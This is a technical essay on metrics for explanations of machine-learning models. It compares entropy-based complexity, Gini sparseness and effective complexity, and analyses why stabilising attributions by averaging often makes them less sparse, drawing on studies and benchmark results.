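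The maximum complexity depends on what counts as a feature. If every colour value in a 224 × 224 image counts, the maximum is 11.92. The *Complexity* metric in Xplique, a Python library for explaining neural networks, averages the colour channels first, so each pixel counts once and the maximum is 10.82.

Grouping doesn't help when the relevant area is large. *On the Effectiveness of Methods and Metrics for Explainable AI* (2025), a study of remote-sensing images, gives the example of an image labelled "forest" that is almost entirely trees. A good explanation should arguably spread its weight widely, but the sparsity metric Gini sparseness preferred a compact and misleading one. Entropy also gives its worst score to an even spread.

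### Comparing datasets with different numbers of features

A complexity of 1.0 is close to the maximum for a dataset with 3 features, but very low for one with 100, where the maximum is 4.61. Averaging raw scores over several datasets also gives more influence to datasets with many features, since their scores can have a wider range.

Dividing by $\ln d$ puts every score between 0 and 1. The applicant's explanation scores 0.898 / 1.099 = 0.82, and a perfectly even spread scores 1 on any dataset. The division doesn't change the ranking of methods within a dataset, because it divides all their scores by the same number.

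But normalisation does not make scores equally meaningful across datasets with different numbers of features. If four features share the weight equally, the normalised score is 0.5 for a dataset with 16 features and 0.25 for one with 256, although the reader has four reasons to consider in both cases. If the lender added seven features that its model ignored, the applicant's normalised score would fall from 0.82 to 0.39 without any change in her reasons. Converting categories into columns of zeros and ones can have a similar effect, because it turns one feature into many, most of which may have no attribution.

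Whether the normalised score or the effective number of features is better depends on the question. The normalised score shows how concentrated an explanation is compared with the most diffuse one possible. The effective number of features is closer to how much there is to read, and adding irrelevant features doesn't change it. Saifullah and colleagues avoid the choice by ranking the methods separately for each dataset and model, then averaging the ranks. Ranking removes the difference in scale but also discards the size of the gaps between methods, so they add significance tests.

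### Gini sparseness

Economists use the Gini index to measure inequality of income. Chalasani, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Concise Explanations of Neural Networks using Adversarial Training*, apply it to absolute attributions. With the shares in increasing order, $p_{(1)} \le \dots \le p_{(d)}$, the index is

$$G = 1 - 2\sum_{k=1}^{d} p_{(k)}\,\frac{d - k + 0.5}{d}$$

The Gini index is 0 when all features have equal shares and $1 - 1/d$ when one feature has the entire share. Unlike with complexity, a higher value means a sparser explanation. The applicant's explanation scores 0.333, out of a maximum of 0.667 for three features.

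Irrelevant features have a large effect on the Gini index. Adding seven features with zero attribution would raise the applicant's index from 0.333 to 0.8, while her complexity would stay at 0.898. Chalasani and colleagues found a related problem with MNIST, a set of images of handwritten digits. The images are mostly black, so even an ordinary model can produce explanations with a high Gini index. They therefore reported how much the index rose relative to an ordinary model trained on the same data.

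Entropy and the Gini index can disagree even when the number of features is the same. The table compares two explanations on both metrics and on two others. One is the ratio of the $L_1$ length (the sum of the absolute attributions) to the $L_2$ length, which *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues, 2026) uses to measure sparsity. The other, from *Gender Bias in Explainability* (2025), is the share of features whose absolute attribution is at least 0.1.

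| Metric | (0.7, 0.15, 0.15) | (0.5, 0.5, 0) | Sparser explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complexity (lower is sparser) | 0.819 | 0.693 | (0.5, 0.5, 0) |
| Gini sparseness (higher is sparser) | 0.367 | 0.333 | (0.7, 0.15, 0.15) |
| $L_1/L_2$ ratio (lower is sparser) | 1.367 | 1.414 | (0.7, 0.15, 0.15) |
| Share of features at 0.1 or above (lower is sparser) | 1.00 | 0.67 | (0.5, 0.5, 0) |

Complexity ranks (0.5, 0.5, 0) as sparser than (0.7, 0.15, 0.15) because the first explanation leaves out one feature. The Gini index and the $L_1/L_2$ ratio rank the second as sparser because it has one dominant feature. Either could reasonably count as simpler, since the first gives two equal reasons and the second gives a main reason and two minor ones.

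### Effective complexity

The metrics in the table use only the attributions. Effective complexity, which Nguyen and Rodríguez Martínez (2020), in *On quantitative aspects of model interpretability*, proposed, also uses the model. It is the smallest number of top-ranked features that nearly determine the prediction:

$$k^* = \min\Big\{k : \mathbb{E}\big[\ell\big(f(x),\, f(x_{M_k}, X_{\text{rest}})\big)\big] < \epsilon\Big\}$$

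Here $M_k$ is the set of $k$ features with the largest absolute attributions. These keep their original values, while the others, $X_{\text{rest}}$, take random ones. The loss $\ell$ measures how much the prediction changes, and $\epsilon$ is the largest average loss the evaluator will accept. The metric is thus the number of features needed to reach a fixed level of faithfulness.

Nguyen and Rodríguez Martínez tested it on a function of six variables, two of which have no effect:

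$$f(x) = \tfrac{2}{3}e^{x_0 + x_1} - x_3 \sin(x_2) + x_2$$

At the chosen input, the gradient method, Input × Gradient and Integrated Gradients all gave non-zero attributions to the four variables that matter. The effective complexity was 3 for the gradient and Input × Gradient, but 4 for Integrated Gradients. The variable $x_2$ is dispensable because, with $x_3$ fixed at its input value of 0.99, changing $x_2$ moves the output by less than 0.17. However, Integrated Gradients ranked $x_0$ below $x_2$ and $x_3$, even though $x_0$ has a much larger effect, so keeping $x_0$ meant keeping all four.

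Integrated Gradients had a much lower effective complexity than the other two methods on a text classifier, though this result comes from a single news excerpt. All three methods gave non-zero attributions to 25 words, but the effective complexity was 17 for the gradient, 13 for Input × Gradient and 6 for Integrated Gradients. To check this, the researchers kept that many top-ranked words from each explanation and replaced the others with random words. The predicted class stayed the same 77%, 75% and 76% of the time, respectively, so 6 words from Integrated Gradients preserved the prediction about as well as 17 from the gradient.

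Effective complexity depends on the order of the features but not on the sizes of their attributions. For the same model and input, (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) and (0.34, 0.33, 0.33) always get the same score, even though their entropies are 0.90 and 1.10. The score also depends on the tolerance, the loss and the choice of random values. It is slow to compute because the evaluator has to run the model repeatedly while removing features in order. In Saifullah and colleagues' tests on document classification, metrics that work this way took about 3 seconds per explanation.

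Saifullah and colleagues also compared the rankings these metrics gave across three tasks, eight datasets and four models. Complexity, Gini sparseness and a third metric computed from the attributions alone had correlations of about 0.54 to 0.66 with each other. Effective complexity had only a very weak correlation with complexity and Gini sparseness, and none with the third metric. This isn't surprising, because the definitions have so little in common, but it means that which methods rank as sparse in a benchmark can depend heavily on the choice of metric.

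### Do people find sparser explanations easier to use?

In experiments, shorter explanations often save time and can make a model easier to predict, which supports part of the usual argument for low complexity. There is much less evidence that shorter explanations improve decisions.

Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation*, recruited 900 people online and analysed the answers of the 367 who passed practice questions and met the study's other criteria. The explanations were sets of if-then rules about the food or medicine that imaginary aliens needed, so participants could not rely on prior knowledge. They used the rules to predict a recommendation, check one, or say whether a change in the alien's circumstances would affect it. In the experiment on length, the rule sets had 2, 5 or 10 lines.

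Each additional line added about 1 second to the response time, and each new concept in the rules added about 6 seconds. Participants also rated longer explanations as harder to use. But neither length nor the number of new concepts had a significant effect on accuracy, perhaps because participants were told to put accuracy before speed. The exact times don't carry over to feature attributions, since the study tested rule sets. But the extra time for new concepts suggests that a count of features misses something important if some of the features are unfamiliar.

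Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, studied something closer to feature attributions. They ran four experiments in which 3,800 participants estimated apartment prices with the help of a linear model. The model used either two features or eight, and participants saw either its coefficients or only its predictions. Everyone saw the same eight facts about each apartment, and the two-feature and eight-feature models made the same predictions for the typical apartments in the test.

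People who saw the coefficients of the two-feature model guessed its predictions most accurately, and people who saw all eight coefficients of the larger model guessed least accurately. But in the first experiment, people who saw the simple model's coefficients followed its advice no more closely than people who saw only the eight-feature model's predictions, even though following it more closely would have made their estimates more accurate. The researchers chose a sample size that gave them an 80% chance of detecting a $50,000 difference, so a smaller effect remains possible.

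Seeing the coefficients also made people worse at correcting a serious mistake. The model's prediction was much too high for an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms, and people who could see how the model worked stayed closer to that prediction. The difference essentially disappeared when the researchers added a message pointing out the unusual layout. They suspect that the coefficients had distracted people from the facts about the apartment.

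Dinu, Bigham and Kolter (2020), in *Challenging common interpretability assumptions in feature attribution explanations*, varied the number of attributions. They showed 796 people bar charts of the top 1 to 19 features from two models of Airbnb prices and asked which model would be more accurate. The number of features had no detectable effect on the answers (an estimate of 0.02 in log-odds, with a 95% interval from −0.03 to 0.06). However, the explanations helped so little with this task that their length could hardly have mattered much. People were right 61.6% of the time with SHAP and 50.9% to 54.2% of the time with the coefficients of two kinds of linear model, compared with 54.8% with random attributions.

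Longer lists may even help when each feature comes with its attribution. In *CoAX* (2026), showing simulated users more features made them worse at understanding the model if they had no explanation, but better if they had attributions.

Oliveira e Silva and colleagues studied a more realistic task, and their results go against the assumption that sparser explanations are clearer. In 3,735 reviews, 37 people, including five professional fraud analysts, judged whether cases such as loans or card payments were risky. The explanations came from eight versions of Shapley values, which differ in what they substitute for a missing feature. The version that was sparsest on average compares each case only with others whose model outputs fall within a chosen range. Its odds of being rated clear rather than confusing were 0.68 times the average. The version with the highest odds, at 1.52 times the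 average, was only moderately sparse.

Sparser explanations were also associated with lower confidence. The least sparse version raised confidence the most, multiplying the odds of a higher rating by 1.58 compared with no explanation. But none of the eight versions reliably improved accuracy, so the extra confidence was not clearly a benefit.

This is weak evidence about sparsity because the eight versions also differ in other ways. For example, the sparsest version was also the least stable, which might have confused people who reviewed many cases. The screen also showed only the four features with the largest attributions, so participants never saw most of the minor features that raise a complexity score. An explanation with 20 effective features took up as much space as one with four.

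People can also find an explanation too simple. *Predicting Satisfaction of Counterfactual Explanations from Human Ratings of Explanatory Qualities* (2025) uses human ratings of complexity from −2 (too simple) to +2 (too complex), with 0 as the ideal. The explanations were counterfactuals, which describe how an input would have to change to get a different result. Many of the 30 scenarios had average ratings near 0, but people found some slightly too simple and others slightly too complex. Entropy has no ideal middle point and always gives its best score to an explanation with a single feature.

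## Why does raising stability often lower sparsity?

The definitions of average sensitivity and complexity do not require one score to rise when the other falls. A method that ignores the model can score 0 on both, as the constant explanation (1, 0, 0) did.

A faithful explanation can also score 0 on both measures. If the lender's model were a linear function of income alone, the gradient would be the same for every applicant and non-zero only for income. The measures conflict when explanations must reflect a model that uses several features together, or different features for different applicants.

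This happens with the earlier example, $f(x_1, x_2) = \max(x_1, x_2)$. Its gradient has a complexity of 0 everywhere, but the feature with all the weight switches across the line $x_1 = x_2$. An explanation that changes little across that line must either give both features some weight or put all the weight on the wrong feature on one side.

### Averaging spreads the weight

Many methods, including SmoothGrad, stabilise an explanation by averaging. Bhatt and colleagues' Aggregate Valuation of Antecedents (AVA) averages the Shapley values of the nearest data points, giving closer points more weight.

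Averaging helps stability because distance is convex. Suppose we mix two methods, $g_1$ and $g_2$, with weights $w$ and $1 - w$. When the input changes, the mixture changes by the same weighted sum of the two methods' changes. The length of a sum is at most the sum of the lengths, so

$$\mu_A\big(w g_1 + (1-w) g_2\big) \le w\,\mu_A(g_1) + (1-w)\,\mu_A(g_2)$$

Bhatt and colleagues prove this inequality, which guarantees only that a mixture's average sensitivity is no higher than the weighted mean of its methods' average sensitivities. They overstate the result when they describe the mixture as no more sensitive than any of those methods. For example, an equal mixture of a constant method and one with an average sensitivity of 0.236 scores 0.118, which is worse than the constant method's 0.

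Yeh and colleagues prove a similar result for smoothing over nearby inputs. The smoothed explanation's max sensitivity is at most the weighted average of the original's max sensitivity over the inputs being averaged. Smoothing can therefore make an explanation less stable where it was already stable. For example, with a radius of 0.1, the max sensitivity of a ReLU's gradient is 1 at an input of 0.05 and 0 at an input of 0.3. Averaging over uniform noise of up to 0.5 turns the gradient's jump at zero into a gradual rise, and the max sensitivity becomes 0.1 at both inputs.

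Averaging moves complexity in the opposite direction because entropy is concave. If all attributions are non-negative and every explanation has the same total, the complexity of the average is at least the average of the complexities. In an extreme example from Bhatt and colleagues, the explanations (−1, 0) and (0, 1) each have a complexity of 0, but their mean, (−0.5, 0.5), has a complexity of $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$, the maximum for two features. The minus sign does not matter here because each feature has a non-zero attribution in only one of the explanations, so nothing cancels.

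We can work out exactly how much complexity rises. Let $p_{k,i}$ be the share of feature $i$ in explanation $k$, $w_k$ the weight of that explanation, and $\bar p_i = \sum_k w_k p_{k,i}$ the average share. Writing $H$ for entropy,

$$\sum_k w_k \sum_i p_{k,i} \ln\frac{p_{k,i}}{\bar p_i} = \sum_k w_k \sum_i p_{k,i}\ln p_{k,i} - \sum_i \bar p_i \ln \bar p_i = H(\bar p) - \sum_k w_k H(p_k)$$

The first expression is the Jensen-Shannon divergence, a standard measure of how much distributions differ, and the last is the rise in complexity. Since they are equal, averaging raises complexity by exactly the amount that the explanations differed. The rise is zero only if all the explanations had the same shares, in which case there was no instability to remove.

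For the loan applicant and her three neighbours, averaging raises complexity by a small amount, 0.052. The mean complexity of their four explanations is 0.922, while the averaged explanation, (0.5, 0.375, 0.125), has a complexity of 0.974. The effective number of features is 2.45 for the applicant's own explanation and 2.65 for the averaged one.

Averaging can increase complexity much more when the explanations disagree more. The average of $n$ explanations can exceed their mean complexity by up to $\ln n$, when they have equal weights and no features in common. Pinsker's inequality, a standard result in information theory, implies that an equal average of two explanations adds at least one-eighth of their squared $L_1$ distance. The explanations for the applicant and her third neighbour are 0.6 apart in $L_1$ distance, so averaging them must add at least 0.045, and it actually adds 0.051.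 Smoothing therefore tends to reduce sparsity most where the original explanations were least stable.

Concavity gives a weaker guarantee if the explanations have different totals, because those with larger attributions dominate the average. For example, (10, 0) and (0.5, 0.5) average to (5.25, 0.25), whose complexity is 0.18, below their mean complexity of 0.35. But as long as no attributions cancel, the average is at least as complex as the sparsest explanation in it.

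### Features of nearly equal importance

Sparsity can also reduce stability when a method has to choose between features. Suppose income and debt each have an attribution of about 0.50, and each attribution varies independently by up to 0.02 between similar applicants. A method that gives all the weight to the larger one has a complexity of 0. But either feature is about equally likely to be larger, so two similar applicants get different explanations about half the time. Each switch from (1, 0) to (0, 1) is an $L_2$ change of 1.41, so the mean change is about 0.71. Keeping both features raises the complexity to 0.69 but almost eliminates the change.

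The result is different if the features are clearly unequal:

| Typical attributions | Features kept | Complexity | $L_2$ change between similar applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 and 0.50 | Larger only | 0 | 0.71 on average |
| 0.50 and 0.50 | Both | 0.69 | At most 0.06 |
| 0.60 and 0.40 | Larger only | 0 | 0 |
| 0.60 and 0.40 | Both | 0.67 | At most 0.06 |

With attributions of 0.60 and 0.40, the same feature ranks first every time, so keeping only that feature improves both average sensitivity and complexity. But it makes the explanation less faithful, because it leaves out a feature with 40% of the attribution. Selecting features reduces stability only when the gap between the last feature kept and the first one dropped is small compared with the usual variation.

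A softer rule has the same problem. Instead of dropping the smaller attribution, a method could raise both to the tenth power and rescale them to sum to 1. This turns (0.52, 0.48) into about (0.69, 0.31). Complexity falls only from 0.69 to 0.62, but the largest possible change between similar applicants grows from 0.06 to 0.54. Any rule that exaggerates small differences between features also exaggerates small changes in those differences.

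Near-ties are common when features are correlated, because a model can often use either one. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, prove that in this situation no ranking of features can have all of these properties:

- **Faithful:** it follows the order of importance in the model.
- **Stable:** it stays the same when someone retrains the model.
- **Complete:** it puts one feature above the other in every pair. (This has nothing to do with the completeness of Integrated Gradients.)

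The proof starts with two equally good trained models, one that relies more on income than on the debt-to-income ratio and one that relies more on the ratio. A complete ranking has to put one of these features first, say income. If the ranking is stable, it also puts income first for the second model, which is wrong. Caraker and colleagues report that the two features typically correlate at about 0.7 to 0.85 in lending data, and that SHAP can rank income first in roughly half of 20 retrained models.

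Their solution is to average the attributions over many retrained models, which produces a tie between interchangeable features. A tie gives weight to both, so stability again comes with higher complexity. The increase depends on how strongly a single model favours one of the features:

- **Lasso**, a linear regression that sets many coefficients to exactly zero, keeps one feature from a correlated group and drops the rest. For a pair, going from one feature to a tie raises the complexity from 0 to 0.69.
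- **Gradient-boosted trees** favour whichever feature the first tree happens to use. At a correlation of 0.9, the simplest version of the theory predicts that this feature gets 5.3 times the weight of the other. In experiments the ratio was only 1.3 to 2.5, depending on the depth of the trees. A ratio of 2 between two features gives a complexity of 0.64, so a tie adds only about 0.06.

This theorem is about how a model's overall feature importances change with retraining. Average sensitivity measures how an explanation changes when the input changes and the model stays fixed. The theorem therefore doesn't prove that the two metrics conflict, although the same kind of near-tie causes problems in both settings.

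A different response is to tell the reader which features are interchangeable. *Quantifying uncertainty and stability among highly correlated predictors* (2025) gives an example with two pairs of substitutes. A single model with all four features would be redundant, so the paper suggests reporting the four two-feature models that use one feature from each pair. Each model is sparse, and the full set doesn't depend on an arbitrary choice. But the reader must read several lists instead of one, and the complexity of any single list doesn't capture that extra work.

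### The theorem on sparse learning algorithms

*Sparse Algorithms Are Not Stable* (Xu, Caramanis and Mannor, 2012) gives the best-known formal result on this conflict. It proves that a sparse learning algorithm cannot be stable, where stability concerns changes to the training data. An algorithm has a uniform stability bound of $\beta_m$ if removing any one of $m$ training examples changes the loss on any possible test point by at most $\beta_m$. For a stable algorithm, this bound shrinks as the training set grows.

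Their main example is Lasso, which minimises the prediction error plus a penalty on the sum of the absolute coefficients. Ridge regression, also called Tikhonov regularisation, penalises the squared coefficients instead. Its stability bound shrinks in proportion to $1/m$, but it generally leaves all the coefficients non-zero.

An earlier paper by the same researchers, *Robust Regression and Lasso* (2008), contains a short proof for Lasso that uses duplicated features. The idea is easiest to see with one feature and an exact copy of it:

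1. Add a training example in which the original feature is 0, the copy is not, and the correct output is 0.
2. With this example in the data, Lasso can put all its weight on the original. It then predicts 0 for the added example, which is correct.
3. Remove the example. The original and the copy are now identical in the training data, so putting all the weight on the copy is an equally good solution.
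4. If Lasso returns that solution, its prediction for the removed example is no longer 0.

Xu and colleagues choose the data so that this error is the largest the algorithm could make on a point whose correct output is 0. Collecting more data doesn't reduce this worst case.

The two methods' penalties cause this. If the two features need a combined coefficient of $c$, Lasso's penalty is the same for every split with matching signs, including $(c, 0)$ and $(0, c)$. Ridge's penalty is lowest at $(c/2, c/2)$, so ridge has a single solution, which weights both features equally. As an explanation, that solution has a complexity of 0.69, compared with 0 for $(c, 0)$ or $(0, c)$.

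The 2008 paper also proves that Lasso's solution minimises the worst-case error when each feature in the training data may contain a limited amount of noise. This kind of robustness protects the quality of the fit but not the choice of features, so a sparse model can predict reliably while its list of important features changes.

The theorem applies most directly to attribution methods that train a sparse model to produce the explanation, such as LIME with Lasso. LIME trains this model on altered copies of the input, and it draws new copies for each input and usually for each run. The theorem concerns worst-case changes in loss, so it doesn't estimate how often the coefficients will change. The proof uses exact duplicate features, which are unlikely in LIME because it usually alters features independently. In a small sample, however, some features can still be almost equally good candidates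 for selection.

The theorem applies only by analogy to Integrated Gradients and the gradient method, because these methods don't fit a new model to data. It does not prove that every sparse explanation has high average sensitivity, since the constant single-feature explanation is a counterexample.

### How the arithmetic contributes

Part of the conflict comes from how the metrics are calculated. If two explanations $p$ and $q$ have non-negative attributions, their dot product can't be negative, so

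$$\|p - q\|_2^2 = \|p\|_2^2 + \|q\|_2^2 - 2\,p \cdot q \;\le\; \|p\|_2^2 + \|q\|_2^2$$

When attributions add up to 1, spreading them over more features makes the vector shorter. An explanation that divides its weight equally among 100 features has a length of 0.1, so two such explanations are at most 0.14 apart, even if they have no features in common. Two single-feature explanations that use different features are 1.41 apart. A complete change of features therefore adds ten times as much to average sensitivity when each explanation uses one feature as when each spreads its weight equally over 100.

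The same thing happens with smaller changes. Suppose half the features in an explanation gain 50% and the other half lose 50%. An explanation with two equal features moves from (0.5, 0.5) to (0.75, 0.25), an $L_2$ distance of 0.354, while one with 100 equal features moves only 0.05.

Rescaling each explanation to an $L_2$ length of 1 removes this effect, and both changes then have a distance of 0.46. Two non-negative explanations with no features in common are always 1.41 apart, however many features each one uses. If an evaluator instead divides explanations by their totals before computing average sensitivity, some of the resulting conflict with complexity will come from that choice of normalisation.

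The length of an explanation also depends mostly on its largest attributions, which complexity doesn't fully capture. The earlier example, with half its weight on one feature and the rest spread over 1,000 others, has 63 effective features. Two explanations like it can be up to 0.71 apart, while two that spread their weight equally over 63 features can be at most 0.18 apart.

Complexity still limits how much explanations can change after they are rescaled to unit length. Only an even spread of shares reaches the maximum complexity of $\ln d$, so explanations close to the maximum must be close to one another. At a complexity of 0, there are $d$ possible sets of shares, each giving everything to a different feature, and they are as far apart as non-negative explanations can be. Very high complexity therefore guarantees stable shares, while low complexity allows either perfect stability or very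 large changes.

Mehrpanah, Gamba and Azizpour (2026), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Attribution via Implicit Regularization*, prove a version of this for attention weights. These weights set how much each part of a transformer's input influences the others, and some attribution methods use them as explanations. Softmax makes the weights positive and makes them sum to 1. Raising the minimum entropy allowed for the weights shrinks the largest possible $L_2$ change in them, which reaches zero when the weights have to be uniform. Mehrpanah and colleagues attribute this limit to the fixed sum and note that it doesn't depend on softmax in particular.

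They tested this on vision transformers trained with different learning rates, which set the size of each training step. The average attention entropy was about 5.3 in every layer shown at the lowest rate, close to the maximum, and between 4.0 and 4.9 at the highest. For ordinary attention, weights further from uniform were also easier to shift with a small, deliberately chosen change to the input. They measured these shifts after rescaling to unit $L_2$ length, so the shorter length of spread-out explanations doesn't account for the pattern.

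They then replaced softmax with attention whose weights have no fixed total. With one choice of activation function, higher learning rates now made the attributions both more concentrated and harder to change. This is evidence that the conflict isn't inherent in concentrated explanations. But the result required a different model and depended heavily on the activation function, and the higher learning rates made training less reliable.

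### When averaging lowers both scores

Averaging raises complexity only if attributions don't cancel. Gradients often contain noise that is positive in one copy of the input and negative in the next, and averaging removes much of it.

Suppose one feature has a true attribution of 1, and 100 irrelevant features each have noise of size 0.1 with a random sign. Averaging 25 independent copies divides the typical noise by 5, to 0.02. The true attribution stays the same. Both scores improve:

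| | One copy (noise of 0.1) | Average of 25 (noise of 0.02) |
|---|---|---|
| Complexity | 4.49 | 3.71 |
| Effective number of features | 89 | 41 |
| Typical $L_2$ change, no normalisation | 1.41 | 0.28 |
| Typical $L_2$ change, absolute attributions total 1 | 0.13 | 0.09 |
| Typical $L_2$ change, $L_2$ length of 1 | 1.00 | 0.28 |

The improvement in stability looks much smaller when the absolute attributions are scaled to add up to 1. Removing noise shrinks their total, so dividing by the total makes the remaining noise larger again.

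If a method takes absolute values before averaging, as some do for image heatmaps, the noise can't cancel. In this example, each irrelevant feature would keep an attribution of 0.1, and the complexity would stay at 4.49 however many copies were averaged.

Averaging can increase complexity when the noise always has the same sign. Suppose each explanation being averaged gives a weight of 1 to the true feature and to one irrelevant feature chosen at random from 100. Each explanation has a complexity of 0.69. Averaging many of them leaves half the weight on the true feature and spreads the other half over all 100 irrelevant ones, which raises the complexity to 3.0. The average is far more stable and clearly gives the true feature the largest attribution, but it has 20 effective features instead of 2.

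One of Bhatt and colleagues' procedures for lowering complexity provides an example of cancellation, although they don't describe it that way. The procedure repeatedly searches the mixtures of pairs of explanations for the least complex one. For an image of a handwritten 4, it found a mixture with a complexity of 3.208, compared with 3.688 for the least complex single explanation. Concavity rules out such an improvement if each feature's attributions all have the same sign, so some positive and negative attributions must have cancelled. Bhatt and colleagues did not report whether this mixture was also more stable.

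Cancellation can also improve faithfulness. Yeh and colleagues prove an upper bound on the infidelity of a smoothed explanation, and the bound is lower when the original explanation's errors have different signs at neighbouring inputs. The result also requires the model's output to change much less between those inputs than the explanation does. Under those conditions, most of the variation in the explanation is error, and removing it brings the explanation closer to the model. If the model relies on different features for neighbouring inputs, averaging mixes accurate explanations of different behaviour. Whether smoothing makes real explanations sparser therefore depends on how much of their variation is this kind of error, which has to be measured.

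Changing the model can also make explanations both stable and sparse. Adversarial training teaches a model to resist small, harmful changes to its inputs. *Explaining the Saliency Map Sparsity of Adversarially-Trained Neural Networks* (2026) describes how this produces sparse gradient explanations, while ordinary training produces noisy ones. If an attacker can change every feature by up to $\varepsilon$, the output can change by roughly $\varepsilon$ times the sum of the absolute gradients. Training the model to resist such attacks therefore penalises that sum, much as Lasso penalises the sum of absolute coefficients, and pushes many gradients towards zero. Yeh and colleagues found that adversarial training also makes gradient explanations less sensitive and more faithful. Retraining doesn't help a lender explain decisions that an existing model has already made, because the retrained model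 may reach the same decisions for different reasons.

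## Do attribution methods show the trade-off in experiments?

Experiments don't show a consistent trade-off between stability and sparsity. When Bhatt and colleagues averaged neighbouring explanations, stability improved on all three of their datasets, but sparsity clearly got worse on only one. Across different attribution methods, the more stable ones are sometimes sparser and sometimes less sparse, and changing the stability metric can reverse the result on the same images.

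### Averaging neighbours' explanations

Bhatt and colleagues compared ordinary SHAP with AVA, their method, which averages the Shapley values of a point's nearest neighbours. The table gives the means and spreads they report.

| | Adult | Iris | MIMIC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average sensitivity, SHAP | 0.16 ± 0.11 | 0.22 ± 0.25 | 0.47 ± 0.12 |
| Average sensitivity, AVA | 0.07 ± 0.07 | 0.13 ± 0.18 | 0.31 ± 0.13 |
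| Complexity, SHAP | 1.94 ± 0.26 | 1.36 ± 0.36 | 2.33 ± 0.23 |
| Complexity, AVA | 1.93 ± 0.24 | 1.24 ± 0.32 | 2.61 ± 0.29 |

Average sensitivity fell by 56% on Adult, 41% on Iris and 34% on MIMIC. Complexity rose only on MIMIC, where the effective number of features went from 10.3 to 13.6 out of 17. The falls in complexity on Adult and Iris are well within the spreads, so they are weak evidence that averaging made explanations sparser, but they do suggest that it added little complexity on those two datasets.

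On the Adult dataset, the largest percentage improvement in stability came with no visible rise in complexity. We would expect a rise from the entropy argument alone, because averaging explanations that differ raises complexity unless some of their values cancel. Positive and negative Shapley values for the same feature may have cancelled, but this was not tested.

The standard deviation reported for complexity on Iris, 0.36, is also too large if the scores are in nats. Iris has four features, so complexity can't exceed 1.39 nats, and scores between 0 and 1.39 that average 1.36 can't have a standard deviation above about 0.2. The code may have used base-2 logarithms, which would make the maximum 2. In that case, the number of effective features on MIMIC still rises, but by less, from 5.0 to 6.1.

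Bhatt and colleagues did not report how faithful AVA's explanations are. AVA explains a patient's prediction using only other patients' Shapley values, so its explanations could be more stable because they leave out what is unusual about that patient.

### LATEC's ranking of 17 methods

*Navigating the Maze of Explainable AI* (Klein, Lüth and colleagues, 2024) compares many more methods. Its benchmark, LATEC, applies 17 attribution methods and 20 metrics to images, three-dimensional medical volumes and point clouds, which represent an object as a set of points in space. For each type of input, Klein, Lüth and colleagues used three datasets and three models, one of them a transformer. They scored explanations of 50 inputs for each combination and ranked the methods on each metric, with 1 as the best rank.

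Six of the metrics measure stability, which the paper calls robustness. Three measure sparsity: complexity, Gini sparseness and a simplified effective complexity that counts the attributions above a threshold.

On images, two methods seem to show a trade-off between robustness and sparsity. Expected Gradients has the best mean rank for robustness, 4.2, but comes last on all three sparsity metrics. LRP comes first on all three sparsity metrics but has a mean robustness rank of 11.2.

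However, that contrast comes almost entirely from the three relative stability metrics, on which Expected Gradients always ranks 1st and LRP 15th. On max sensitivity, LRP ranks 6th and Expected Gradients 7th, so LRP is slightly more stable by that measure, as well as much sparser. The relative stability metrics make up half of the mean robustness rank. On images, each method's ranks on the three metrics differ by at most one, so the mean counts nearly the same result three times.

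Klein and colleagues don't report how stability and sparsity correlate across methods, but we can calculate this from their published ranks. The table gives the Spearman correlation between each stability ranking and the mean sparsity rank. A negative value means that more stable methods tend to be less sparse, as the trade-off predicts, while a positive value means they tend to be sparser.

| Stability metric | Images | Volumes | Point clouds |
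|---|---|---|---|
| Max sensitivity | +0.58 | +0.77 | −0.13 |
| Local Lipschitz estimate | +0.63 | +0.77 | −0.14 |
| Continuity | −0.23 | −0.17 | +0.86 |
| Relative input stability | −0.58 | −0.59 | −0.81 |
| Relative output stability | −0.59 | −0.45 | −0.71 |
| Relative representation stability | −0.60 | −0.42 | −0.77 |
| Mean robustness rank | −0.33 | −0.03 | −0.43 |

Continuity changes the input step by step along one axis and measures how much the explanation varies. The other metrics use small random changes.

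LATEC doesn't include average sensitivity. Max sensitivity is the closest substitute. By that metric, images and volumes show the opposite of a trade-off.

Three methods make point clouds look like an exception. They use a transformer's attention weights as the explanation, so they don't work on the other models. On point clouds, they are the three most stable methods by max sensitivity and the three least sparse. Without them, the correlation for max sensitivity is +0.64 on images, +0.80 on volumes and +0.79 on point clouds. The correlation for relative input stability stays negative, at −0.53, −0.62 and −0.61.

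These correlations come from only 17 methods for images and volumes, and 14 for point clouds. With 17 independent methods, a correlation would have to be beyond about ±0.48 to be statistically significant at the 5% level, so the −0.33 for mean robustness could easily be due to chance. Klein and colleagues also found that Integrated Gradients, Input × Gradient and DeepLIFT behave very similarly, so the methods aren't independent and provide less evidence than the same number of independent methods would.

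All three sparsity metrics treat each pixel separately, so they rank methods that highlight a whole region, such as Grad-CAM, as complex. Klein and colleagues find this counterintuitive because those methods' heatmaps look more localised and less noisy to them.

### Why the sign depends on the metric

Relative stability can penalise sparse explanations heavily because it divides each feature's change by that feature's own attribution. If this explains the negative correlations, sparse methods should rank worse on relative stability than on max sensitivity.

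Attribution methods show the trade-off on images, point clouds and volumes. On images, the 7 sparsest methods all rank worse on relative input stability than on max sensitivity, and the other 10 all rank better. DeepLIFT drops from 2nd to 13th, while Expected Gradients rises from 7th to 1st. On point clouds, the 5 sparsest methods all rank worse and none of the other 9 does. Volumes follow the same pattern, except that one pair of methods is out of order.

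The numerator of relative input stability is a much more likely cause of this pattern than the denominator, which measures the change in the input and so doesn't depend on the attribution method. This isn't conclusive, because the metrics may also use different amounts of noise. A researcher could test this explanation by using LATEC's public heatmaps to recalculate relative stability without dividing by each attribution.

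Klein and colleagues give a similar explanation for LRP. They suggest it ranks low on robustness because it highlights very few features, and such a small set can change quickly in relative terms.

The positive correlation with max sensitivity may also be partly an artefact of how LATEC rescales each explanation before scoring it. A common way to rescale is to divide by the largest attribution, which gives explanations that use many features a larger $L_2$ norm. Suppose again that half the features gain 50% and the others lose 50%. If each explanation is scaled so that its largest attribution is 1, the $L_2$ change is 0.67 for 2 equal features and 4.7 for 100, which favours sparse methods. Scaling the attributions to add up to 1 favours diffuse methods instead, because the change is then smaller for 100 features than for 2.

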